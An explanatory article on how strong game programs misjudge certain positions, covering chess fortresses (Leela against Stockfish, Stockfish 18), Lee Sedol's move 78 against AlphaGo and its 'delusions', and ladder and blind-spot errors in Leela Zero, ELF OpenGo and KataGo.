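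Two further experiments tested whether the training helped the program solve new positions. In the first, the program trained on 36 positions chosen at random and solved 15 of the other 17. In the second, it trained on everything except Penrose's original position and its variations, 17 positions in all, and solved only 2 of them.

The first result alone would be weak evidence, because always answering "draw" would do about as well. But the program had not simply learned to answer "draw", since that would also have solved 15 of the 17 positions in the second experiment. It had apparently learned to judge particular fortresses and ones much like them. Training on known fortresses therefore corrects how a program judges those fortresses, but an opponent who finds a new kind may still succeed.

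### A team of different players

The researchers hoped that a varied team would solve positions that a single player fails to solve. Its ten players share one network, and an extra input selects which player the network acts as. The whole team plays only as many training games as AlphaZero alone.

The first player is rewarded only for winning, drawing or losing, as usual. The others also receive a reward for putting their pieces on different squares from their teammates:

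r = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

- ψᵢ records how often player i has each piece on each square, averaged over its games.
- ψⱼ records the same for the teammate whose play is most similar.
- d is the distance between these two records.
- ℓ is the distance that the designers want.
- φ describes the board after the current move.

The product of the last two factors is positive if the pieces stand where player i has them more often than its teammate does. The bracket determines whether the player is rewarded for seeking such boards or for avoiding them. If d is half of ℓ, the bracket is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and the player earns a reward for being different. If d equals ℓ, the bracket is zero and only the result of the game matters. If d is one and a half times ℓ, the bracket is about −2.4, and the player earns a reward for being more like its teammate. Without this limit, a player could become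 very different by playing badly.

The players developed their own habits. Most pushed their centre pawns, while one tended to move its g-pawn and put a bishop behind it. Choosing the best player for each opening made the team about 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero. The team also solved more of the ordinary tactical puzzles.

The gain on fortresses was small. With the long search, at least one player was right on 55 percent of the Penrose set, compared with 45 percent for AlphaZero. The difference is about five positions and comes from one training run. An engine could not use all of that gain in play, because it would have to pick out the player that was right. Choosing a player by its search results did no better than always using the first one.

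The selection rule may be partly to blame, since it usually favours the player with the highest score. When the side to move has the extra material, a player that correctly evaluates the position as a draw gives it a lower score than one that wrongly evaluates it as a win, so the rule selects the wrong player. When the side to move has less material, as in Penrose's position, a draw scores higher than a loss, so the rule selects the player that correctly evaluates the position as a draw.

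### Leela's fortress against Stockfish

Top engines can make this error in their own games, not only in composed positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Stockfish did so against Leela, which was using a network that Monroe and Chalmers had trained. Leela was losing the game, number 189 of the rapid event at the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, but built a fortress and drew.

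At the critical point, only king to g7 held the draw. Stockfish scored the position +7 in its own favor after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99 percent chance of winning, for more than 100 moves. At least two pawn moves or captures must have restarted the fifty-move count for the game to last that long, so the fading of scores as the count rises had little chance to take effect.

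Monroe and Chalmers later gave the position to a larger network of the same type. Without any search, it gave the move king to g7 a probability of 92.8 percent and estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3 percent and of a loss at 21.5 percent. Both networks are transformers, which can relate any two squares of the board directly. AlphaZero's network passed information between nearby squares, one layer at a time. Transformers may handle fortresses better, because a fortress often depends on pieces and pawns that are far apart, but Monroe and Chalmers did not compare the two designs on a set of fortresses.

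They chose the game as a showpiece, so it is not evidence of how often Leela misjudges fortresses. An earlier study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, which Zahavy and colleagues summarise, found that even the best of several Leela networks failed on some fortresses after a million visits. In many cases, very few of those visits went to the right move. In others, Leela chose the right move but still evaluated the position incorrectly.

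### Stockfish 18

Stockfish's developers could have added special code for fortresses, as Crystal's did. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *generalisation isn't actually that important* argues that this hasn't been worth the extra complexity, and that the developers could probably fix the problem if they accepted a slightly weaker engine. This is plausible, because checking for fortresses takes a little time at every position and helps in very few games. Someone who replied agrees that such a fix is possible but thinks the engine has a deeper flaw, which is that it judges a position piece by piece, while a human takes it in as a whole.

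Stockfish 18, released in 2026, takes a more general approach. The Stockfish team says the engine now adjusts its evaluations using patterns found during the search, and that this and other changes make it significantly better at evaluating fortresses. Roughly, if searches repeatedly return lower scores than the network gave for positions with a certain pawn structure, the engine lowers the network's scores for other positions with that structure. This suits fortresses because their pawns hardly move, but the correction works only after the search has found some lines that end in a draw.

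The developers published no fortress results with the release, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The Penrose figures above end with Stockfish 15, released in 2022.

### What a fortress is worth to an opponent

This weakness helps an opponent most when the engine can choose between a fortress and a real win. If the engine scores the fortress at +7 and the win at +5, it picks the fortress and draws a game it could have won. An opponent who recognises the fortress can therefore offer material to lead the engine into it, as Hazai did with his queen.

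Humans have occasionally drawn against engines by building a fortress. In 2002 the grandmaster Ilya Smirin was in trouble against Hiarcs. He let it have a strong pawn two squares from promotion because the pawn kept Black's king out. He then offered to exchange bishops, and Hiarcs accepted. Smirin brought his knight back to complete the barrier and drew with a knight against a bishop. More recently, Nakamura drew with Mittens, a computer opponent on Chess.com, using tactics like those he had used against Rybka.

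To reach a fortress, the weaker player has to survive the opening and middlegame, keep the right pawns on the board and find a barrier with no gap. This is difficult because a top engine usually wins long before then, and most of the ways it can win do not involve positions close to a fortress. A player who drew one game in 20 by reaching a fortress and lost the rest would score 2.5 percent.

A drawn fortress also doesn't prove that an engine is exploitable in the game-theoretic sense. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as nearly all experts believe, an opponent who draws with Stockfish gets only the result that perfect play by both sides would give. Stockfish has only failed to punish the opponent's earlier mistakes. The opponent can do better than a draw only if the engine takes risks to avoid one, as Rybka did against Nakamura and Zappa. Engines that recognise fortresses have no reason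 to take those risks, and even an engine that doesn't recognise them can move its pieces back and forth until the game is drawn under the fifty-move rule.

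## Early Go programs and Lee Sedol's move 78, up to 2019

By the 2020s, a weaker player could hope for at most a draw against a top chess engine. In Go, professionals could beat the best programs until 2015, and for most of that time even amateurs could win after giving the program a very large handicap. Handicaps between human players rarely exceed nine stones, but in 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur player, gave 29 to Many Faces of Go, one of the leading programs of the day, and won.

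Müller was much stronger than the program, but that alone hardly explains his win at 29 stones. Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong amateurs, and one handicap stone should make up for one rank. Programs on the Internet Go Server a few years later ranked at about 15 to 20 kyu, and even a 7 dan is only 26 ranks above 20 kyu. The rule is loose for such large handicaps, but the result fits what players of the period found, that someone who knew a program's weaknesses could overcome a handicap that should have been hopeless.

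### From 29 stones to four

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. For almost forty years, programmers relied mostly on hand-written rules for recognising local shapes, combined with short searches of local fights. Their programs handled many specific situations well but played poorly across the board as a whole. Faster computers barely helped, because more search could not correct a rule that misjudged a shape. The program repeated the error wherever that shape appeared, so an opponent could exploit it in every corner.

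Progress came when Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. Handicap games against humans give a rough record of the change.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Stones given to the program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Go Intellect | youth players | 15 | lost all three games |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Martin Müller | 29 | lost |
| 2010 | MogoTW | Catalin Taranu, professional 5 dan | 7 | won |
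| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, professional 9 dan | 5, then 4 | won both games |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, professional 9 dan | 4 | won |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan | none | won 5–0 |

In 2009 the program Fuego beat a 9-dan professional without a handicap on a 9-by-9 board, where there is much less to search than on the full board. Müller (2016) reports in *Mastering the Game of Go*, slides from a lecture he gave during Lee Sedol's match, that programs before AlphaGo still needed a handicap of three or four stones against top professionals on the full board. Strong amateurs could also compete with these programs without a handicap. In 2014 Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German 6-dan amateur, lost the first game of an even match against Crazy Stone by a point and a half but won the match.

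### What random games misjudge

The Monte Carlo programs judged positions by playing random games to the end, which gave them weaknesses of their own, particularly in three kinds of position.

In a capturing race, two neighbouring groups both lack the two eyes they need to live, and each player tries to fill the other group's liberties first. Suppose Black's group has five liberties, White's has four, and it is White's turn. A human can work out by counting that White needs five moves and Black needs four, so Black captures first even though White starts.

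Random players do not race. They put stones all over the board, and the outcome depends on which group happens to run out of liberties first. If each liberty they fill is equally likely to belong to either group, Black wins the race when at least four of the next eight liberties filled are White's. The probability is

163/256 ≈ 0.64

The program therefore counts a certain win as a 64 percent chance. If Black needs to win two such races to win the game, the random games give 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41 percent, so the program evaluates a won game as a probable loss. Searching ahead can correct this only by playing out both races, which requires a large search because the players can mix the moves of the two races in many orders.

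Random playouts also gave wrong results for seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. Programmers usually let the simulated players pass only when their remaining moves would fill their own eyes, so one of them would eventually play into the seki and lose a group that was in fact safe.

The third kind is a narrow trap, in which only one line of play refutes a move. If the refutation takes three exact moves and the player has 50 choices each time, a random game will contain all three about once in 50³ = 125,000 attempts. A program that plays 10,000 random games from the position will most likely never find the refutation, and will score the losing move as almost perfect.

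Averaging delays the effect of a refutation even after the search finds it. Suppose a move has had 1,000 visits with an average value of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search then discovers a reply that makes the move worth 0. Even if every later visit goes to that reply, the average takes another 800 visits to fall to 0.5. Minimax, which counts only the best reply, would change the score at once.

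Human players had reason to seek complicated fights against Monte Carlo Go programs, the reverse of the quiet play Levy and Kasparov had used against chess engines. Alpha-beta chess engines were best at short tactics and worst at long plans, whereas Monte Carlo programs were better at judging the whole board than at finding the one move that decided a fight.

Programmers reduced these errors by making the moves in the simulated games less random. They first wrote simple rules for choosing moves and later trained the rules on example games. Müller describes the resulting simulations as acceptable but hard to improve, and says that researchers thought it hopeless to judge a Go position without playing it out. AlphaGo's value network did judge positions without playing them out, but the version that DeepMind described in January 2016 also played a quick simulated game from each new position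 and gave its result the same weight as the network's estimate.

### Game 4

AlphaGo won the first three games of its five-game match against Lee in Seoul in March 2016, which decided the match. Lee played White in the fourth game, on 13 March. He took territory along the edges and in the corners and let AlphaGo build a large framework of stones across the top and centre. To win, he would have to invade that framework.

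Japanese players call this strategy *amashi*. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, said that Lee had been trying it without success since the second game (Garlock 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). AlphaGo chose moves by its chance of winning, even if they left it only half a point ahead, so it was very good at protecting a small advantage. *Amashi* suited this opponent because it could make the whole game depend on one invasion, leaving no small advantage to protect.

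Lee invaded at the top with moves 40 to 48. AlphaGo gave up four stones elsewhere and gained the initiative. Lee probed its position with moves 72 to 76 but did not provoke a mistake, and commentators had begun to think his position was lost.

At move 78 Lee placed a white stone on L11, between black stones on K11 and M11, a move Go players call a wedge. (Players name a point by its column, A to T without I, and its row, counted from the bottom.) The stone had two liberties, L10 below it and L12 above. AlphaGo, playing Black, could have reduced these to one by playing L10. It instead played K10 at move 79, next to one of its own stones, which left both liberties open. Lee followed up strongly at move 82, and his stones in the centre eventually broke out.

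Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, posted during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but had noticed only at about move 87. In a later message, quoted in NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he explained that the value network had put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 percent at move 79, and that the figure "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo spent about a minute on move 79, as it usually did, and longer on move 87.

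AlphaGo's play then became much worse. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, described moves 87 to 101 as typical mistakes of a Monte Carlo program. Such a program maximises its chance of winning, and when every sound move appears to lose, its best chance may seem to be a threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it. A professional answers the threat at once, but the opponent in a simulated game may have many moves to choose from and sometimes misses the answer, so the threat seems worth trying. Each failed threat loses points or gives up a possibility that might have been useful later.

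Commentators thought Lee had taken the lead by move 92. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called AlphaGo's move 105 the final losing move. AlphaGo played well again between moves 131 and 141, but too late to recover, and resigned after move 180, when its estimated chance of winning had fallen below 20 percent. If An and the other commentators were right, AlphaGo lost its advantage at move 79 and then lost the game through its moves after 87.

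### Did the wedge work?

Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan professional, called move 78 a divine move, and the name stuck. Other professionals soon doubted that it worked. Redmond called it brilliant on the day, but by the next morning, after going through the game carefully, he was convinced that it "didn't actually work".

The doubts centre on L10. Within hours, apetresc (2016) asked in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, on the Go forum Life in 19x19, whether White had a better answer to it than a ko. In a ko, the players can take turns capturing a single stone, but each must make a threat elsewhere before recapturing. Black had plenty of threats nearby and would probably have won the ko.

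According to replies in the thread, Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan professional, and Zhang Dongyue, a 5-dan, looked for a good continuation for White after L10 and found none. An posted the line An thought strongest for Black, who answers on L10 and later protects a cutting point. Cho Hyeyeon, another 9-dan, wrote that the wedge failed even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position. One contributor passed on a better line for White, who gives up on breaking out, takes about ten points off Black's area at the top and gains about fifteen on the right. This would have kept the game close but not won it.

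Lee told the press conference that he had looked for another move and found none, and that the praise puzzled him. He did not claim to have found a refutation. The evidence suggests that the wedge was the best practical chance in a lost position, and that L10 would have answered it. But this evidence comes from people who analysed the game within days, and Solomon, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, noted that neither Gu nor Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, had examined L10 in their broadcasts.

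L10 was also hard for humans to find. An said that he had not noticed it while watching the game, so a professional could have missed it too. But no professional would have carried on for eight plies with a 70 percent estimate and then played a series of pointless threats.

Müller suggested that the fight was difficult for a search program because White had many threats against several targets, and they worked only when all were combined. If there were five threats, for example, White could choose one or more of them in 31 ways, and only the full set would succeed. White could also play the five in 120 orders, some of which might fail. A search that tries one or two threats at a time finds that they fail, lowers the average values of those moves, and searches other moves before it has combined all five. A human can start from the aim of breaking out and work out which threats it requires.

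### One in ten thousand

After the match, Google wrote that move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. It gave the same figure for AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, but specified there that this was the chance of a human playing the move. AlphaGo's policy network had first learned from human games to predict the next move, so the figure for move 78 is most likely the probability the network gave that move.

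The PUCT rule gives an idea of what such a low probability does to a search. An unvisited move with prior probability P has n(a) = 0, so its exploration term is c · P · √N. Take P = 0.0001 and c = 1.5, and suppose that the average value of the favoured move is 0.05 above the value that the search assumes for the unvisited one. The unvisited move gets its first visit when

1.5 × 0.0001 × √N = 0.05

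so √N ≈ 333 and N ≈ 111,000. This leaves out the favoured move's own exploration term, which is small by then. Including it would raise the figure to about 130,000 if the favoured move had nearly all the probability. The constant and the value gap are illustrative, not AlphaGo's actual settings. The result depends strongly on the prior: at 1 in 1,000, the first visit would come after about 1,100 visits.

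These are visits to a single position deep in the tree, where Lee was about to play. One visit is also much less than an analysis, which would have to work through the replies and the replies to those. So AlphaGo had probably examined the wedge very little before Lee played it.

The low prior explains why AlphaGo did not prepare for the move, but not why it replied as it did. Once Lee had played the move, the search started from the new position, and the prior no longer affected it directly. One contributor to the forum thread suggested an indirect effect. Monte Carlo tree search can keep the part of its tree below the move the opponent plays, so if the move was expected, the program can reuse analysis from earlier turns. After the wedge, AlphaGo had almost none to reuse and had to choose a reply from about a minute of new search.

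Another contributor doubted that more time would have helped, since AlphaGo's estimate stayed high for eight more plies even though it searched again on each turn. This suggests that the main fault was in the evaluation. If the value network and the simulated games both scored White's stones as trapped, a longer search would have kept returning the same wrong answer until it reached positions where the stones had visibly escaped. The chess engines that scored a fortress as a win had the same problem.

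### Whether Lee could do it again

Before the last game, Müller asked whether Lee's win in the fourth had been a fluke or whether Lee had worked out how to beat AlphaGo. Lee asked to play Black, to show that he could win with either colour, and again took territory early.

AlphaGo soon exchanged two moves in the bottom right, and its group there died. Redmond said that move 48 in this fight looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). He also wondered whether the program had missed a standard capturing technique that human players learn as a pattern but that takes many moves to work out from scratch.

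Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015 and then advised DeepMind, examined the program's records. Its estimated win rate had barely changed when the group died, and Fan writes in *Challenge Match*, his commentary on the last game, that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". A steady estimate is weak evidence by itself, because the estimate also stayed steady for eight plies after the mistake in game 4. But later play in the last game supported it. AlphaGo used the dead stones to make a large gain at the top of the board. Its estimate was above 70 percent by move 68, 84 percent at move 90 and 92 percent at move 144, and Lee resigned after 280 moves.

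Lee beat AlphaGo once, in game 4, with a move that depended on the exact position. The general strategy behind it failed in the other games where he tried it, so the win was not an exploit in the strict sense. Nobody outside DeepMind could test whether AlphaGo would repeat its error, because the company never released the program.

The game showed that a program could be stronger than any human and still badly misjudge some positions. David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, accepted this at the press conference. According to beSUCCESS, he said that because AlphaGo improved through self-play, it was hard to predict where there would be "holes in its knowledge", and that internal tests alone were a poor way to find them. NPR reported that DeepMind's programmers were also not good enough at Go to look for the weaknesses themselves.

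### Delusions and self-play

DeepMind's researchers came to call errors like the one in game 4 "delusions." In a delusion, the program misjudges a whole situation, such as whether a group is alive, and bases its play on that misjudgment for many moves.

AlphaGo's developers could have corrected the position from game 4 by hand, but that would have left all the weaknesses Lee had not found. In a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Silver argued that nobody can list a program's errors in a game as large as Go, so the program needs a way to correct them itself, and self-play provides one. If the program misjudges a position, some way of playing will exploit the error. A program that keeps playing itself should eventually find that way of playing, lose games it had predicted it would win, and learn from them. The corrected program then plays itself again and finds the next error.

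The training formula shows how strong the correction can be. A 70 percent chance of winning corresponds to v = 0.4 on the scale from −1 to +1. If the game ends in a loss, then z = −1, and the first term of the formula is

(−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96

A win would have made it only 0.36. If the program keeps losing from such positions, training lowers its estimate until it matches the results.

All of this depends on the program reaching the position and on one side playing the right move there. A move with a prior of 0.0001 would rarely be played in self-play without help, so AlphaGo Zero's training added random noise to the probabilities for the move about to be played. The noise made up a quarter of each probability. With 250 legal moves, the average noise per move is 0.25/250 = 0.001, ten times the prior of Lee's wedge. With the same illustrative constants as before, the search would first try the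 wedge after about 1,000 visits instead of about 111,000, within the 1,600 visits that AlphaGo Zero used for each training move. The noise was deliberately uneven, so a given move received almost none on most turns, but over millions of games many unlikely moves would be tried.

Trying a move is still not enough if it needs several unlikely follow-ups. The search added no noise deeper in the tree, so if the network also gave those follow-ups tiny probabilities, the move would look bad after a few visits and the program would not play it. Silver's argument works only for errors that self-play can discover in steps, each looking promising enough to lead to the next.

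DeepMind's next major version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 games in a row against professionals online between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie 3–0. DeepMind estimated that Master was three stones stronger than the version that had played Lee. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 and beat Master 89–11.

Master is the more useful comparison for the diagnosis because it used the same training method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the simulated games in its search. If Master no longer had delusions, it lost them without giving up either, so better networks and more effective self-play must have removed them.

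The results show an enormous gain in strength, but they are weaker evidence about delusions. The professionals who played Master were mostly trying to play good Go, at fast time limits, against an opponent they could not practise with. Even if Master had lost an average of one game in 30 to such errors, it would have had about a 12 percent chance of winning 63 in a row. AlphaGo Zero's wins over its predecessors are weaker evidence still, because the programs shared much of their design and neither was set up to find the other's blind spots. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders surprisingly late in its training, although human beginners learn them early. The direct test was to train a program solely to find such errors, which researchers first did against a top Go program, KataGo, in 2022.

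### Fine Art and HanDol

Lee retired in November 2019, describing AI as an opponent that nobody could defeat. In an interview that month with the South Korean news agency Yonhap, he said that move 78 would not have worked if AlphaGo had answered it correctly, and that he had won the game because of a bug. He said a similar bug still occurred in Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent that could beat top professionals. Fine Art was hard to beat even with a two-stone handicap, he said, but when it lost, it lost in a very strange way.

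His remark conflicts with the idea that self-play would soon remove such errors, but it is only a strong player's impression. He named no position and gave no count of games. Tencent may also have trained Fine Art less thoroughly than DeepMind trained AlphaGo. Even so, Fine Art showed that a program could become that strong and still make such errors.

Lee ran into another one a month later, in his three-game farewell match against HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN. In the first game, on 18 December 2019, he had two handicap stones but gave White the usual 7½ points of komi. Yeo Dong-eun of the Korean outlet My Daily reported that Lee attacked more than players with a handicap usually do and got into difficulties. A large black group on the right was surrounded and might have died, and HanDol's estimate of its chances of winning rose at one point to 30 percent.

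Lee then played a move, by coincidence move 78, that threatened to enclose three of the white stones surrounding his group. HanDol answered in the wrong place after misreading a ladder, a long chase in which one player repeatedly reduces the other's stones to a single liberty. Lee trapped the three stones, and HanDol resigned after 92 moves. Yeo says even a beginner could have read the ladder. Lee again said that his opponent's mistake was close to a bug.

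Because of the handicap, this win was not an exploit either. The handicap may also have helped cause the error, since a program that learns mostly from even games sees few positions like the ones it faces when it starts two stones behind. Lee lost the second game, played without a handicap, and the third, in which he again had two stones. The mistake in the first game involved a ladder rather than five threats that worked only in combination. A ladder usually leaves each player only one sensible move at a time.

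## Ladders and other known errors of self-taught Go programs, 2017 to 2022

HanDol made a familiar kind of mistake when it misread a ladder in 2019. Programs that learned Go by AlphaGo Zero's method had struggled with ladders from the beginning. By 2019, three such programs were public, so outsiders could study the problem.

Gian-Carlo Pascutto started the first, Leela Zero, in 2017, and volunteers donated the computing time to train it (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 and beat the Leela Zero of the time by 980 games to 18. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street created KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo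 overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of the computing.

### A ladder move by move

In an example position, White has a stone on D4 and Black has stones on C4, D3 and E3. The white stone has two liberties, D5 and E4, and it is Black's turn.

| Ply | Move | White's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black D5 | E4 |
| 2 | White E4 | E5, F4 |
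| 3 | Black F4 | E5 |
| 4 | White E5 | E6, F5 |
| 5 | Black E6 | F5 |
| 6 | White F5 | F6, G5 |

After ply 6, the front of the chase looks the same as it did after ply 2, but one point higher and one point further right. White has only one way to extend each time, and Black then fills one of the two liberties the extension leaves. If nothing blocks it, the chase runs to the opposite corner, where Black captures 30 stones on ply 59.

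A white stone on Q16 reverses the result. White's group connects to it on ply 46 and then has three liberties, so Black can no longer reduce it to one. By then Black's stones are spread along both sides of the chase, and White can attack them two at a time. A player therefore loses heavily by starting a ladder that fails, or by running from one that works, since each extension adds a stone to the loss.

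Because the moves in a ladder are forced, a beginner can follow the diagonal across the board and look for a white stone on or near it, without calculating 59 plies.

Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later than capturing races, ko and endgame play, perhaps partly because of the design of its network. Each layer combines information from a point and the points around it, so a stone on Q16 takes at least 12 layers to affect the evaluation of D4. A network of 20 blocks has about 40 such layers, which is enough in principle, but it must also learn in training how to use them to follow a ladder's zigzag. Tian and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (2019) suspected that their own network memorised particular cases instead, and thought it likely that each extra length of ladder needed extra training.

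### Why search is a poor substitute

A search could follow the ladder to its end, but Facebook AI Research points out that it has to pick the correct move many times in a row. Suppose the policy network gives each correct move a probability of 0.8. For a ladder of 40 plies, the whole line gets

0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00013

or 0.013 percent of the weight. If visits followed these probabilities, a search of 1,600 visits would reach the end of the ladder 0.2 times on average, and one of 6,400 visits 0.85 times. Four times as much search makes up for only about six extra plies, because 0.8⁶ is about a quarter. Better probabilities help far more. At 0.95 per move, the line would get 13 percent of the weight.

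This is close to the worst case. Wu notes that the PUCT rule spreads visits roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities when all moves have the same value. If the network scores the wrong moves lower, the search visits them less. A chaser who plays on the wrong side usually lets the stones escape at once, which is easy to evaluate, so the search often narrows to the right line.

The search still needs enough visits to follow the ladder to the end. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a series of tests of Leela Zero on the forum Life in 19x19, xela put the length of a ladder at about 60 moves. If the ladder starts even a few moves into a variation, the search may have too few visits left to reach the stone that decides it, the same horizon effect that chess programs showed in the 1970s.

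### Ladders in ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

To measure the problem, Tian and colleagues took 100 games with ladders from an online server where their early version had played other programs, and extracted the decisive position from each. They rotated and reflected each position to get eight versions of it, then counted how often the network chose a wrong move at successive stages of its training, which covered 20 million games.

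The error rate fluctuated widely. It rose whenever the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the network, and fell while the learning rate stayed constant. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally reduced the errors, but some remained even late in training, and Tian and colleagues concluded that the program never fully mastered ladders. The test positions came from games in which a ladder had mattered, so the test is a poor guide to how often the program would go wrong in an ordinary game.

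The professionals did find the weakness during play. ELF OpenGo's estimate of its chances of winning dropped suddenly in some of the 20 games, and Tian and colleagues give ladders as an example of the cause. The professionals had no time limit, while the program took up to 50 seconds per move, or about 80,000 visits. The professionals still lost every game, because the program otherwise played so well that they could not keep the advantage they had gained.

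The retrained version did better on at least one of these ladders. In the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a strong amateur tried both networks on a position from a game against a professional. After a few thousand visits, the original network still ran from a working ladder, and the retrained one did not. He thought the retrained network might still make the mistake with about 1,600 visits if the search stopped at the wrong moment.

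Leela Zero's users had also complained that it couldn't read ladders, particularly around the time its network grew from 15 to 20 blocks. One of the 20-block networks misjudged the ladder in *How LZ reads out ladders*, whereas a 40-block network seemed to evaluate it correctly without any search. A contributor wondered whether Leela Zero just needed a bigger network, but cautioned that this was only one position. If so, the larger network fixed the weakness, though it takes about twice as long to evaluate each position.

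### Inputs that KataGo does not have to learn

Wu used ordinary code to detect ladders in KataGo instead of waiting for the network to learn them through training. Before the network evaluates a position, the code works out which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder and gives the network the result as an input. Other inputs mark the stones that were capturable one and two turns earlier, and the points where a move would catch the opponent in a ladder. The calculation is as reliable for the 59-ply ladder from D4 as for a short one, whether or not the training games contained it. Earlier Go programs had used similar inputs, but AlphaGo Zero's designers gave their network only the stones and the history of the game because they wanted it to learn everything else.

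KataGo could become strong without these inputs, and so without exact information about ladders. When Wu removed all the Go-specific inputs, along with two small rules about the end of the game, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same level. Self-play corrects ladder errors slowly, perhaps partly because they lose few games and so have little effect on the training data.

KataGo's inputs also mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. A human can easily count liberties by tracing a group with a finger, but a large group causes a network the same difficulty as a ladder. Just before their capture, the 30 white stones in the example above have one liberty left, in the corner farthest from D4. To evaluate the stone on D4, the network has to pass that information along the whole chain. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela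 Zero reads ladders, mentions positions in which Leela Zero failed to recognise that a large group was one move from capture.

KataGo's network is given a count of each group's liberties only up to three, and this count does not show whether the group will live. The programs that later beat KataGo did so by capturing large ring-shaped groups.

Another change makes it easier to learn from a misjudged group. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, as well as who will win. Suppose KataGo loses a game because 30 stones die after the network predicted they would live. AlphaGo Zero's training would record one wrong result, but not which part of the board caused it. KataGo's training also records an error at each of the 30 points. When Wu removed the predictions of ownership and score, training took 1.65 times as long.

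The score is also useful during play. In its fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo played moves that lost points because every sound move seemed to lose the game. KataGo also considers the margin when it is far behind, which ELF OpenGo and similar programs do poorly, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*.

KataGo still made ladder errors after its network was given the ladder calculation as input. A contributor to the forum thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness* described a game against Leela Zero in which KataGo entered a variation that depended on a ladder and did not detect that the ladder failed until it was too late. After further training, the highest-rated network of that size still recommended the losing move after more than 500,000 visits. The last network from an earlier training run had no trouble with the same ladder, so further training can evidently make a network worse at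 ladders as well as better. The input marks the stones that can be captured now, but the network still has to learn what will follow from that several moves later.

### Blind spots and the Flying Dagger

Once a program stops playing a tactic in self-play, the probability its network gives the move can fall towards zero. KataGo's documentation gives three examples of these blind spots from an older network, in which the correct move had a probability of 0.11, 0.03 and 0.008 percent. The last is slightly lower than the 0.01 percent that Google quoted for Lee's wedge.

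AlphaGo Zero's designers relied on random noise to give such moves a chance. KataGo's training adds two refinements. If a move gets any visits at all, it must get at least

√(2 · P · N)

where P is its probability after the noise and N the number of visits so far. With a probability of 2.5 percent and 600 visits, that makes about five. Without this rule, a good move that looked bad on its first visit might get no second one.

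Even a blind-spot move usually has a higher probability than the hundreds of pointless moves on the board, so KataGo's other refinement is to spread half of the noise evenly and give the other half to moves that stand out in this way. If 25 of 250 legal moves stood out, each would be about five and a half times as likely to receive substantial noise as under AlphaGo Zero's scheme. According to the documentation, nobody has confirmed the benefit in controlled training runs.

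During play, KataGo also learns from its own search, much as Stockfish 18 does. It groups positions by the last two moves and the stones around the latest one. If deeper search keeps lowering the network's scores after a local tactic, KataGo lowers the scores for the same tactic elsewhere in the search tree by 35 percent of the average error. This correction made KataGo 30 to 60 rating points stronger.

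None of these measures was enough for the Flying Dagger, a corner opening named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. It begins when a player invades a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge, and can lead to an extraordinarily complex fight. *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021), a forum post that collects its surprising tactics, describes some lines as outright blind spots for programs trained without special help.

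After its main training run of 2020, the KataGo project trained networks partly on games that started from positions taken from human games and other outside sources. For some networks, these made up 5 to 10 percent of the training games. Some positions came with a hint, a surprising move that the search was then certain to examine. The program still played out the games itself. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the networks should understand the Flying Dagger much better, though still imperfectly, and some may be slightly weaker in games against other versions of themselves. A possible reason is that they had to learn shapes that rarely occur in such games. If so, testing new networks only against old ones would show a loss of strength and miss the improvement.

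A later program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, also had trouble with the opening. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game in which the professional Ryan Li beat it after it badly misplayed the Flying Dagger, even though it used 65,536 visits per move. For a rematch, Li agreed to avoid the opening. The program offered it again on move 11, Li declined, and the game stayed level for many moves. This suggests that his first win depended heavily on the opening, though two games are too few to show how heavily. Opponents can reach this weakness far more easily than most others because the opening can arise within the first dozen moves.

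Training on selected positions does not solve every hard case. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions a notoriously difficult problem from the classic collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, to which AlphaZero-style programs have still given no definitive answer.

### Mirror Go

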